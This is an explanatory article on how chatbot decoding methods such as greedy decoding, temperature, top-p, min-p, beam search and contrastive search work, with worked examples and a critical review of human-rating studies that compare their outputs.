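# How decoding methods affect the match between chatbot outputs and human judgements

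## How a chatbot chooses its words, and what agreement with human judgement means

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The decoding method is the rule that turns the probabilities into particular words. The simplest method always takes the most probable piece. Most others draw at random, usually after discarding the least likely pieces.

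Changing the decoding method requires no new training, and often only a different number in a settings file. Yet the same model may give a repetitive reply to a question under one method and a rambling reply to the same question under another. Whether people judge the replies differently, as more or less helpful, coherent, pleasant in tone or human-sounding, depends partly on how researchers define agreement with human judgement, and their definitions differ considerably.

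### Tokens, probabilities and two sorts of model

A chatbot builds its reply from tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. At each step, the model processes the prompt and the reply so far, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoding method picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the method picks a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

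The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The formula matters later, because the most probable next token and the most probable whole reply can part company.

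What the probabilities mean depends on how developers trained the model. They first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Its probabilities estimate how a document would continue. A base model that receives the question "What is the capital of Malawi?" may well continue with four more quiz questions, because documents containing such a question often do. To make a chatbot, developers then train the base model further on demonstrations of good answers and on people's choices between candidate answers, and the resulting chat-tuned model answers the question.

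This further training also concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which leaves a decoding method fewer likely tokens to choose from. The spread of probability is usually measured by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. On prompts from news articles, the average entropy of the next token was 2.37 for the base model and 0.52 for the chat-tuned one. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is common, the base model was choosing among the equivalent of about eleven equally likely tokens, and the chat-tuned model among fewer than two.

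### One next token under six rules

Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only five tokens. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.50, "great" 0.25, "long" 0.15, "odd" 0.07 and "purple" 0.03. The table shows the chance that each token comes next, as a rounded percentage.

| Token | Plain sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Min-p, 0.1 |
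|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50 | 100 | 73 | 35 | 67 | 56 | 52 |
| great | 25 | 0 | 18 | 25 | 33 | 28 | 26 |
| long | 15 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| odd | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| purple | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the next word is "good" on every run. Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, a 2022 comparison of decoding methods, calls this ancestral sampling and explains that it can produce absurd continuations because the softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. The chance is small at any one step but grows with the length of the reply. If each step carried a 3 per cent risk of a word like "purple", a reply of 50 tokens would avoid such words only about 22 per cent of the time. Holtzman and colleagues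 call these improbable tokens the "unreliable tail". In a real vocabulary, the tail contains tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, which together receive more probability than they should.

Temperature reshapes the whole distribution before the draw. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the new probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. One gets the same result by raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1, which is easier by hand. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. They add up to 0.3408, and dividing each by that total gives about 73, 18, 7, 1 and 0.3 per cent. "Good" used to be twice as likely as "great" and is now four times as likely. At T = 2 the power is one half and the effect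 runs the other way, so that "purple" becomes nearly three times as likely as before. The entropy of the five-token distribution is 1.27 at T = 1, in natural logarithms. It falls to 0.79 at T = 0.5 and rises to 1.50 at T = 2.

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and software generally treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is normally deterministic on one's own machine, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a comparison of language models with people on made-up words, reports some variation from run to run at temperature 0 in models that companies serve over the internet.

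Unlike temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p sampling remove some tokens altogether. They rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1, then draw from those tokens. They differ only in the rule for which tokens to keep, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out the rules side by side. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, these are "good" and "great", whose probabilities add up to 0.75. Dividing each probability by 0.75 gives 67 and 33 per cent.

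Holtzman and colleagues argue that a fixed k works poorly because distributions vary so much from one position to the next. There may be hundreds of reasonable words after "The film was", and a small k makes the text bland. When there is hardly more than one, as after "The Eiffel Tower is in", a large k includes unsuitable candidates, and rescaling raises their probabilities above those the model assigned. Top-p sampling, which they introduced as nucleus sampling, lets the number of candidates vary. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85, "good" and "great" reach only 0.75, so the method keeps a third token, "long", which brings the total to 0.90.

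Min-p sampling removes tokens whose probability falls below a floor. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the floor as a base value multiplied by the probability of the top token, and recommends base values between 0.05 and 0.1 for most purposes. In the example, a base value of 0.1 gives a floor of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. Four tokens remain, including "odd" at 0.07 but not "purple". If the top token had a probability of 0.95, the floor would rise to 0.095 and only that token would remain.

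Their case for min-p rests on how it behaves at high temperatures. In one of their examples, the prompt is a definition of a rainbow that breaks off just before the word "light", to which the model gives a probability of 98.3 per cent. Raising the temperature to 3 cuts that to 34.4 per cent and spreads the rest over a very large number of other tokens. Top-p sampling then has to include many of them to reach its total, so "light" has a chance of only 38.2 per cent. Min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9 and 19.1 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only which tokens are kept, not whether readers prefer the resulting text.

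Settings interact, as that example suggests. In the implementation that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the software applies temperature before making the cut. In the film example, at a temperature of 0.5, top-p with p = 0.85 keeps two tokens instead of three, because "good" and "great" already cover 92 per cent, and min-p with 0.1 keeps two instead of four. At a temperature of 2, top-p keeps four and min-p keeps all five. (Min-p is more permissive here only because a five-token vocabulary has no long tail.) Specifying how a chatbot chose its words therefore requires the configuration, meaning the method together with all its settings, rather than just a label such as "top-p sampling".

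Some methods use more than the model's own probabilities. Contrastive search also penalises tokens that resemble the text so far, and contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a strong model assigns a much higher probability than a weak one does.

### Beam search and the probability of a whole reply

Greedy decoding picks the most probable option at each step, but it can still miss the most probable reply. Suppose a reply has an opening and a continuation. Opening A has a probability of 0.6 and opening B has 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A, perhaps because A can continue in many ways, and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and then its best continuation, which gives a reply with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. B followed by its best continuation has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high.

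Beam search finds it by delaying the choice between openings. It keeps a fixed number of partial replies, called the beam width. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token, computes the overall probability of each extension, and keeps only the most probable ones, up to the beam width. With a width of 2, both openings survive the first step. After the second, the reply from B has a probability of 0.36 and the best one from A has 0.18, so beam search returns the reply from B. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024), in *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, say the method is attractive because it can reach replies that begin with an improbable token but are the most probable overall.

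Beam search can't check every possible reply, so it can drop the most probable one early on. The most probable text is also not necessarily one that anybody wants. Each further token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1, which favours short texts unless the software corrects for length. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more, the larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tended to stop right after the prompt and add nothing.

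### Who can change the settings

People who use the leading commercial models can no longer adjust many of these decoding settings. Shi and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 let developers adjust only temperature and top-p. Since then, companies have withdrawn even those. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 because, it said, lower values might cause looping or worse performance. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and it plans to return an error for them in later generations. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic dropped the same three settings with Claude Opus 4.7. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software tool for the same job, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default.

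In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is switched off. Outside researchers who want to compare decoding methods freely must mostly use models whose weights they can download and run themselves. Applying their results to a leading commercial chatbot involves guesswork, because nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it.

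### What agreement with human judgement can mean

Suppose someone texts a friend that the train is cancelled again and they will be late for a job interview, and the friend writes back, "ugh not again. ring them". A chatbot given the same message might express sympathy, suggest calling the interviewer at once with a realistic arrival time, and offer to draft an apology. It might instead reply, "oh no again?? call them". Most people asked to choose would probably take the longer reply because it is more useful, but the shorter one is much closer to what the friend wrote. Which reply agrees better with human judgement therefore depends on whether agreement means that people prefer the reply or that it resembles what a person wrote.

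Agreement can also mean that the spread of a chatbot's replies, taken over a large number of them, matches the spread of people's answers. Suppose a hundred friends received the same text, and fifty told the sender to ring, thirty only sympathised and twenty made a joke about the railway. A chatbot that sends "oh no again?? call them" every time resembles a real friend on each occasion, but it never produces the kinds of reply the other fifty gave. A chatbot that matched the spread would make a joke one time in five, even though the person on the platform might not want one.

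Papers call all three "human alignment", or something very close to it. Researchers commonly describe training a model on people's preferences as aligning it with humans. They usually report success as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one output to another, and the judge is sometimes another language model. Furniturwala and colleagues use "human alignment" in their title to mean resemblance. They had a model write the next message in real text-message conversations and negotiations over Craigslist listings, then scored how close it came to the human one in politeness, negotiating cues, empathy, length and meaning, among other things. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) also aim for resemblance in *HAL* (short for "Human Aligning LLMs"), but they ask readers which of two chatbots seems more human in conversation. In *CogGym*, a collection of 258 psychology experiments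 for testing models against people, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure "model–human alignment" partly by comparing whole distributions of responses.

The differences matter because there is decent evidence that the measures do not rise and fall together. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) scored human-like tone by how much more probable a text is, according to GPT-2, after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". They applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from datasets that record which replies people preferred or how people used chatbots, and found that people tended to prefer the less human-like reply to the same prompt. In their user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative. The score is a rough measure because it captures only tone and the four annotators who checked it were students who knew the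 project. However, human-written answers did score higher than chatbot answers to the same prompts, as they should.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain why one should expect such a split. Standard preference training rewards a model for replies that people like and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The ideal outcome of that bargain is a distribution proportional to

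p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p(y) is the starting probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model in place. Say the model starts out matching people exactly, and that half of them answer a certain question curtly and half at length. If raters like long answers enough for the exponential to weigh them four times as heavily, the trained model gives long answers 80 per cent of the time. Raters are happier, and the model is a worse picture of the people. The match survives only if raters like every answer that people give equally well.

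A model whose starting distribution differs from the human one could in principle move towards it, but only if people's preferences happened to encode exactly the difference between the two. Yuan and colleagues looked for this in three preference datasets. Their scores identified the human-written answer in a pair nearly every time, but only weakly predicted which answer people preferred, and did no better than chance among answers of similar length. They also trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on human answers, giving extra weight to either popular or unpopular ones. Both weightings made unseen human answers less probable than equal weighting did, and the drop grew as the weighting became stronger.

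Those experiments concern training, but decoding also reweights a distribution, so similar arithmetic applies. Let the five probabilities for the film now stand for the answers of a hundred people, and suppose that the model matches them perfectly. Plain sampling then reproduces the distribution of people's answers. Greedy decoding always gives "good", the answer of fifty people, and drops all the other answers. Total variation distance is a standard measure of such mismatches. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Greedy decoding scores 0.50, top-k with k = 2 scores 0.25, top-p with p = 0.85 scores 0.10 and min-p with 0.1 scores 0.03. Readers might well prefer output without "purple", the answer three people gave, so a cut that makes the distribution less accurate could still improve the ratings.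 Real models do not match people perfectly, and where a model gives too much probability to its tail, cutting the tail can bring its output closer to people on every measure.

Real answers can be just as divided. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) includes a question from the quiz show Family Feud that 49 of 100 respondents answered with "magazines", 43 with "newspapers", 4 with "road signs" and 2 with "billboards". A chatbot that always answers "magazines" gives the most popular reply but is still at a distance of 0.51 from the respondents' answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) states that opinion surveys have no single correct answer, and that a model should be judged by whether its distribution of answers matches the group's.

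Researchers often estimate that distribution without sampling. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per question on its default settings and found that the answers varied little, so to compare distributions they asked the models to state what share of people would choose each option. They took the technique from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4's stated shares differed from the real ones by an average total variation of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people guessing others' opinions. *Speak vs. Know* treats the stated shares as a model's knowledge of what people think and the probabilities of its own answers as its behaviour, and finds that the two measure different things. Decoding acts on the behaviour, so a chatbot can state that 43 per cent of people would say "newspapers" and, under greedy decoding, never give that answer itself.

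## Blind ratings of single passages from greedy decoding and sampling

The most direct way to find out whether people care about the decoding method is to have them rate the quality of passages from one model without telling them which method produced each. These ratings measure agreement with human judgements in the sense of what people prefer.

Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's most probable text tends to be repetitive in open-ended writing, often extremely so. Researchers in machine translation and image captioning already knew that widening a beam search beyond a certain point makes the output worse. Neither finding shows how probable the highest-quality text is, or which decoding method gets closest to that level of probability.

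### A large comparison on GPT-2

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) collected enough ratings to address both points. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model that is tiny by current standards and was not trained for conversation. The scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the study is still better designed than most later ones.

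They gave the model the first 20 words of each of 48 news articles and had it continue each for exactly 30 tokens. They used 20 configurations, five each for temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling, their own method. Temperatures ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, k from 1 (which is greedy decoding) to 1,000, and p from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew ten samples per prompt and configuration, for a total of nearly 10,000 passages.

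The raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task showed a rater one prompt with five continuations from different configurations, to be labelled "High Quality", "Decent", "Passable", "Bad" or "Terrible". In trial runs, some workers misunderstood the labels and others gave the same answer every time, so Zhang and colleagues introduced an entrance test with five continuations to label. To pass, candidates could get at most one label wrong, and only by one step. Of 550 candidates, 136 passed, though the main text gives the number of raters as 146.

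Raters often disagreed about the right label but agreed more on which of two continuations was better. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted the labels into pairwise comparisons. In each comparison, the continuation with the better label scored +1 and the other scored −1, or both scored 0 if their labels matched. A configuration's score was its average over all its comparisons.

The paper's total of over 38,000 paired ratings overstates the amount of evidence, because the ratings come from only 9,650 labels, five for each of 1,930 tasks. The five continuations in each task make ten pairs, and the analysis counts each pair twice, once from either side, which gives 38,600. Zhang and colleagues published a shorter version in 2021 that left out selective sampling and gave the number of configurations as 15. It kept the same totals, which fit only the original 20.

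### Why methods need comparing at equal diversity

Ratings of single passages favour caution. A model that always produced its one best continuation would score very well, although for many purposes it would be useless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", a perfectly reasonable remark that people make all the time. A chatbot that makes no other remark is poor company. They therefore define the goal as

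G(p) = Q(p) + λ × H(p)

where p is the distribution of texts that a configuration produces, Q(p) is the average rating of texts drawn from it, and H(p) is its entropy, which serves as the measure of diversity. The weight λ depends on the task. It can be zero for translation, where one good answer is enough, and should be large for open-ended conversation.

Each sampling method has a setting that trades quality against diversity. If top-p at 0.5 gets better ratings than a temperature of 0.9, the reason may be that top-p at 0.5 gives less diverse text, and a lower temperature might have done just as well. A fair comparison has to match the two methods at several levels of entropy.

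In the film example from the previous section, top-p with p = 0.85 and a temperature of about 0.64 both give an entropy of 0.98, but they distribute probability across the words differently. At that temperature, "good" has a 65 per cent chance, against 56 per cent under top-p, and "odd" and "purple" together have nearly 4 per cent, whereas top-p excludes both. Since the amount of variety is the same, any difference in ratings would reflect which words each method allows.

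Plain sampling from GPT-2 had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, which penalizes a model for giving too little probability to text that people wrote, but penalizes it less for giving probability to bad text. For every method, ratings changed considerably with entropy, and more diverse settings generally received lower ratings.

Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling received similar ratings over a wide range of entropies when they were matched on entropy. Their ratings differed only at low entropy, where top-p scored highest and temperature lowest. All the scores lay roughly between −0.3 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so even the best configurations lost many of their comparisons. For GPT-2, then, the choice of method mattered less than how much variety the setting allowed.

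### The likelihood trap

In a separate experiment, the same team had raters label 100 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with probability until the log probability of the whole continuation reached −58.09, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. If these continuations had 30 tokens, like those in the main experiment, ratings peaked at an average probability of about 14 per cent per token.

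One of their examples starts with a report on the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that had won its first four games of the season. A continuation with a log probability of −177, or about 0.3 per cent per token, is a jumble of unrelated words. One at −74, about 8 per cent per token, contains plausible remarks about the team and its players. The one at −14, about 63 per cent per token, begins with a sensible phrase and then repeats the report's opening. The peak's exact position is uncertain because each point on their curve averages the ratings of only five continuations.

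Plain sampling almost never produces text more probable than the turning point. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the samples in the experiments were that probable. The trap is mainly a risk for methods that seek out probable text, such as greedy decoding and beam search.

Selective sampling was designed to exploit the rising part of the curve. It generates whole continuations by plain sampling, rejects any whose overall probability is beyond the turning point, and accepts the others with a chance that grows with that probability. Raters put it below all the other methods at comparable entropy, which suggests that overall probability is not a good guide to quality even below the turning point.

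Zhang and colleagues found two likely reasons. The first is that the way probability is spread along a passage evidently matters as well as the total. In a further test, they paired continuations with the same overall probability, one produced token by token at a temperature of 0.7 and the other by plain sampling. Raters clearly preferred the one produced at 0.7. A passage with 29 obvious words and one bizarre one can have the same overall probability as 30 moderately likely words, but it reads very differently. The second reason is that a single cut-off doesn't suit every prompt. For some prompts it rejected almost nothing, and for others nearly half of the samples, leaving the worse ones.

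### Low agreement between raters, stable averages

Before collecting the main data, the team ran an A/A test, which repeats a comparison under identical conditions to see how much the result changes by chance. They sent the same 150 tasks to one part of the rater pool at midnight and to another at noon. Both groups preferred top-p to top-k and temperature, and both rated plain sampling far below the other methods. The main experiment produced the same ranking.

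Individual raters agreed much less. In a follow-up, five people rated each of the 150 tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, and got 0.196. Agreement between the midnight and noon groups was almost exactly the same. The team defends the low agreement by arguing that text quality, unlike the contents of a photograph, has no universally accepted standard.

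That seems fair, but with agreement this low, other studies that average only a few dozen ratings will get mostly noise, even though an average over thousands can be stable. The A/A test also covers only one source of error. It shows that similar raters reproduce the result on much the same prompts and the same model, but not whether the result would hold for longer texts or better models.

### Longer passages from newer base models

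Thirty tokens make only a sentence or two, so a repetitive method has little room to repeat itself. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 2.2 million continuations of 256 tokens each, using seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and prompts from news, Wikipedia and fiction. They tested 60 settings across beam search, temperature, top-k, top-p and contrastive search, plus a version of contrastive search that adjusts itself.

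At this length, greedy decoding and sampling already differ very widely on automatic measures. One of their measures multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a passage that are distinct, so 100 means that none of these sequences repeats. Another, which they call coherence, is the average log probability that a separate model assigns to each token. The table gives averages over all models and prompts, with the log probability converted to a probability per token. Greedy decoding appears in their results as top-k with k = 1.

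| Source of text | Variety of word sequences | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 93 | 6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 88 | 11% |
| Greedy decoding | 10 | 47% |
| Beam search, width 50 | 6 | 58% |

People often use words to which a language model assigns fairly low probability, while greedy decoding and beam search produce high-probability, heavily repetitive text. The likelihood trap would lead to this pattern, which appears here in models several years newer than GPT-2.

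In the study's far smaller human evaluation, five native English speakers ranked 39 continuations of each of three prompts, one from each source, for fluency and coherence. That makes 585 judgements, though the paper reports 570. Top-p at 0.95 with Mistral 7B, a base model, was among the top five on all three prompts, with scores from 92.5 to 97.5. Top-k with k = 50 scored 95 on two of them. Contrastive search did equally well at moderate settings but very badly at extreme ones. On the news prompt, beam search with widths of 20 and 50 scored only 2.5 and 5.

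With one prompt per source, a gap of 2.5 points is too small to be convincing, unlike a gap of 90 points. A sampling method can produce an unusually good passage for a single prompt, and a second sample might have ranked much lower. The ranking therefore separates good configurations from terrible ones but can't order the good ones. The variety of word sequences in a passage was almost unrelated to its human score, presumably because the worst settings of contrastive search produced varied but incoherent text.

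### Three evaluations on chat-tuned models

All the passages so far came from base models. Decoding can make less difference to the output of chat-tuned models, and few studies have collected human ratings of that output under different sampling methods. The min-p studies are the best known, but their results are disputed. Three smaller evaluations appear in papers that propose new truncation methods, and in each case the method's inventors ran the evaluation.

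All three methods decide how many tokens to keep from the shape of the distribution:

- Top-H, which Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Top-H Decoding*, adds tokens in order of probability for as long as the entropy of the kept tokens, after rescaling, stays within a set fraction of the entropy of the full distribution, by default 40 per cent.
- P-less sampling, from Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token.
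- Min-k sampling, from Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sorts the logits and cuts where they drop most steeply, after dividing each drop by its rank so that early drops count for more. Temperature doesn't affect where the cut falls.

In the film example, Top-H, p-less and min-k all keep only "good". Top-H's entropy limit is 0.4 × 1.27 = 0.51, and "good" and "great" together have an entropy of 0.64. The p-less threshold is 0.34, and "great" has a probability of 0.25. For min-k, the steepest weighted drop comes straight after "good". These methods can therefore behave just like greedy decoding when the probability is fairly concentrated, and they keep more tokens when it is spread out. In an example from Ding and colleagues, min-k keeps eight tokens after the words "The next word could be".

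**Top-H.** Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recruited 14 PhD students to rate stories by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat-tuned model from Meta, on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt was "Write me a creative story", and each configuration produced three stories of up to 512 tokens. The averages appear below under the paper's headings.

| Method | "Creativity", T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 | "Coherence", T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
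|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 7.57 | 6.28 | 3.57 | 4.78 | 5.78 | 7.57 |
| Min-p | 6.92 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.28 | 5.92 | 6.57 |
| Top-H | 7.35 | 6.57 | 6.42 | 5.42 | 6.42 | 7.07 |

The column headings for creativity and coherence are very probably swapped. In the printed figures, stories become less creative and more coherent as the temperature rises, under every method, which is the reverse of what temperature does. The paper says that the students rated "quality and diversity", in that order, which would make the first set of columns quality and the second diversity. It also reports scores that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave to stories by the same Llama model. For top-p, the average GPT-4o score for narrative flow, which the model's instructions define as coherence, fell from 8.67 at a temperature of 1 to 4.47 at 2. The accompanying text also says that top-p loses coherence at high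 temperatures.

Every average in the table is a multiple of 1/14, truncated to two decimals, so each student apparently gave one score per configuration to the three stories as a set. Raters can judge diversity in a set of stories, and it would be a natural criterion to pair with quality.

With the headings exchanged, the results make sense. At a temperature of 2, top-p's quality falls to 3.57, while Top-H scores 6.42 and min-p 6.00. Top-p's stories are also the most diverse at that temperature, as expected of incoherent text. At 0.7, top-p has the highest quality of the three, 0.22 above Top-H, and at 1 Top-H leads it by 0.29. The paper reports a spread of 0.6 to 1.0 for each average but no significance test. If the spread is the standard deviation across students, the gap at 2 is far too large to be chance, but chance alone would produce gaps about as large as those at 0.7 and 1. Even the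 large gap is based on only three stories per method, all from one prompt.

**P-less.** Tan and colleagues compared stories that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote for 100 prompts from a collection of creative-writing exercises. One story in each pair came from p-less at a temperature of 2 and the other from plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Each pair received four votes, and p-less won 58.8 per cent of the majority decisions. Three of the six annotators were authors of the paper. They individually preferred p-less 57.6, 54.3 and 57.1 per cent of the time, and the outside annotators preferred it 54.9 per cent of the time, so there is little sign that the authors favoured their own method.

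The paper gives no margin of error, but its percentages are consistent with 93 pairs, of which 25 were ties and p-less won 40 of the other 68. A fair coin tossed 68 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. P-less did better among the 22 unanimous pairs, winning 16, but that result is still of borderline statistical significance.

A larger problem is that Tan and colleagues' annotators compared p-less only with plain sampling, which Zhang and colleagues' raters liked least and few people would use by choice. Tan and colleagues still conclude that annotators prefer p-less to "alternative sampling approaches". In their own automatic evaluation, top-p at a temperature of 1 beat plain sampling about as often (62 per cent) as p-less did at a temperature of 2 (66 per cent). The human ratings do suggest that strictly excluding unlikely tokens can keep stories readable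 at a temperature that would ruin them under plain sampling.

**Min-k.** Ding and colleagues compared min-k sampling with a stronger baseline, top-nσ sampling, which keeps the tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature doesn't affect which tokens it keeps either. Four native English speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations, shown in random order within each pair. Half came from Llama 3 8B Instruct and half from Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Raters preferred min-k in 75 pairs and top-nσ in 67, and judged 58 to be ties. Min-k led by 41 to 33 on the Llama model, and the two methods tied at 34 each on the Qwen model.

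The paper reports that the difference is not statistically significant. Without the ties, min-k won 53 per cent of the pairs, and the data are compatible with a true win rate of about 45 to 61 per cent. Ding and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of −0.20 to 0.33 with ties excluded, where a negative value means that raters agreed less than expected by chance. Nearly a third of the pairs were ties, so these raters could probably barely tell the two methods apart. The methods may still differ, because a small difference could easily go undetected with only 142 decided pairs.

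The only large effect in the ratings of chat-tuned models is that scores for top-p fall sharply at a temperature of 2, well above the temperatures people normally use for chatbots. Nearer to ordinary settings, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. None of the three human evaluations included greedy decoding, so they can't show whether sampling makes a chat-tuned model's replies better or worse than always taking the top token.

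### What a single passage cannot show about conversation

Raters who see one passage at a time cannot notice habits that a chatbot repeats across replies. "I don't know" would get a decent rating as a reply to almost any hard question, and its fault appears only when the same chatbot keeps saying it. Similarly, opening with a compliment becomes irritating when twenty replies in a row do it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to add entropy to their objective as a separate term, because their raters could not have supplied it. The 14 students in the Top-H study could compare three stories from the same configuration, but all three answered the same request, whereas a conversation consists of different requests that build on one another.

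Effects can also accumulate from turn to turn, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next probabilities. An odd statement produced by random sampling may therefore affect everything after it. The user might equally well point out the mistake and get a correction, losing a few seconds. A rating of the first reply would be the same in both cases.

Raters also have a different task from users. They didn't ask the question and don't need the answer, so they can judge fluency and relevance more easily than helpfulness. They usually see several passages side by side, which makes small differences easier to notice than they would be for a user reading a single reply. Nearly all the passages in these studies were continuations of articles or fictional stories, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether a reply to a worried or confused person has the right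 tone.

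## Human ratings of contrastive search and contrastive decoding

Contrastive search and contrastive decoding, both introduced in 2022, try to avoid the repetition of greedy decoding and the stray tokens of sampling. They look for probable text but add a second test meant to reject repetitive or bland tokens. Contrastive search needs only one model, while contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one.

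### The two formulas

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, introduced contrastive search. It takes the k most probable tokens, usually between 3 and 10 of them, and gives each candidate v the score

(1 − α) × p(v) − α × s(v)

where p(v) is the token's probability, s(v) is its greatest similarity to any earlier token, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next token. A model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.

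When α is 0.6, a common setting, token A with probability 0.5 and similarity 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.34. Token B with probability 0.3 and similarity 0.4 scores 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.12. The method chooses B, although A is more probable, because A is too similar to something already in the text. When α is 0, there is no penalty and the method is greedy decoding.

The penalty works only if candidates differ in similarity. Su and colleagues found similarities above 0.95 between tokens in the same sentence in the smallest version of GPT-2. If A and B had similarities of 0.97 and 0.95, they would score −0.38 and −0.45, and contrastive search would choose A, just as greedy decoding does. The team addressed this by training the model further to spread out its representations. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, then checked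 38 models across 16 languages and found the problem only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. Most models can therefore use contrastive search without this extra training.

Contrastive decoding comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. It relies on the fact that small models make the same mistakes as large ones, such as repetition and drifting off the topic, but make them more often. A token's score is

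log p_strong(v) − log p_weak(v)

and only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability under the strong model are eligible. Here are three tokens with the fraction at 0.1, which puts the cutoff at 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04.

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Score | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | No |

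Greedy decoding would choose the first token, but contrastive decoding chooses the second, which the strong model considers four times as probable as the weak model does. The third has by far the highest score, but it falls below the cutoff, which is set by the same rule as in min-p sampling. Without the cutoff, contrastive decoding can choose extremely improbable tokens. In an example from Li and colleagues, the token with the highest score is "NetMessage", which has a probability of about three in a billion under the strong model. The cutoff also keeps the method from passing over obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of nearly 0.99, so its score is close to zero, but it is still chosen because no other token passes the cutoff.

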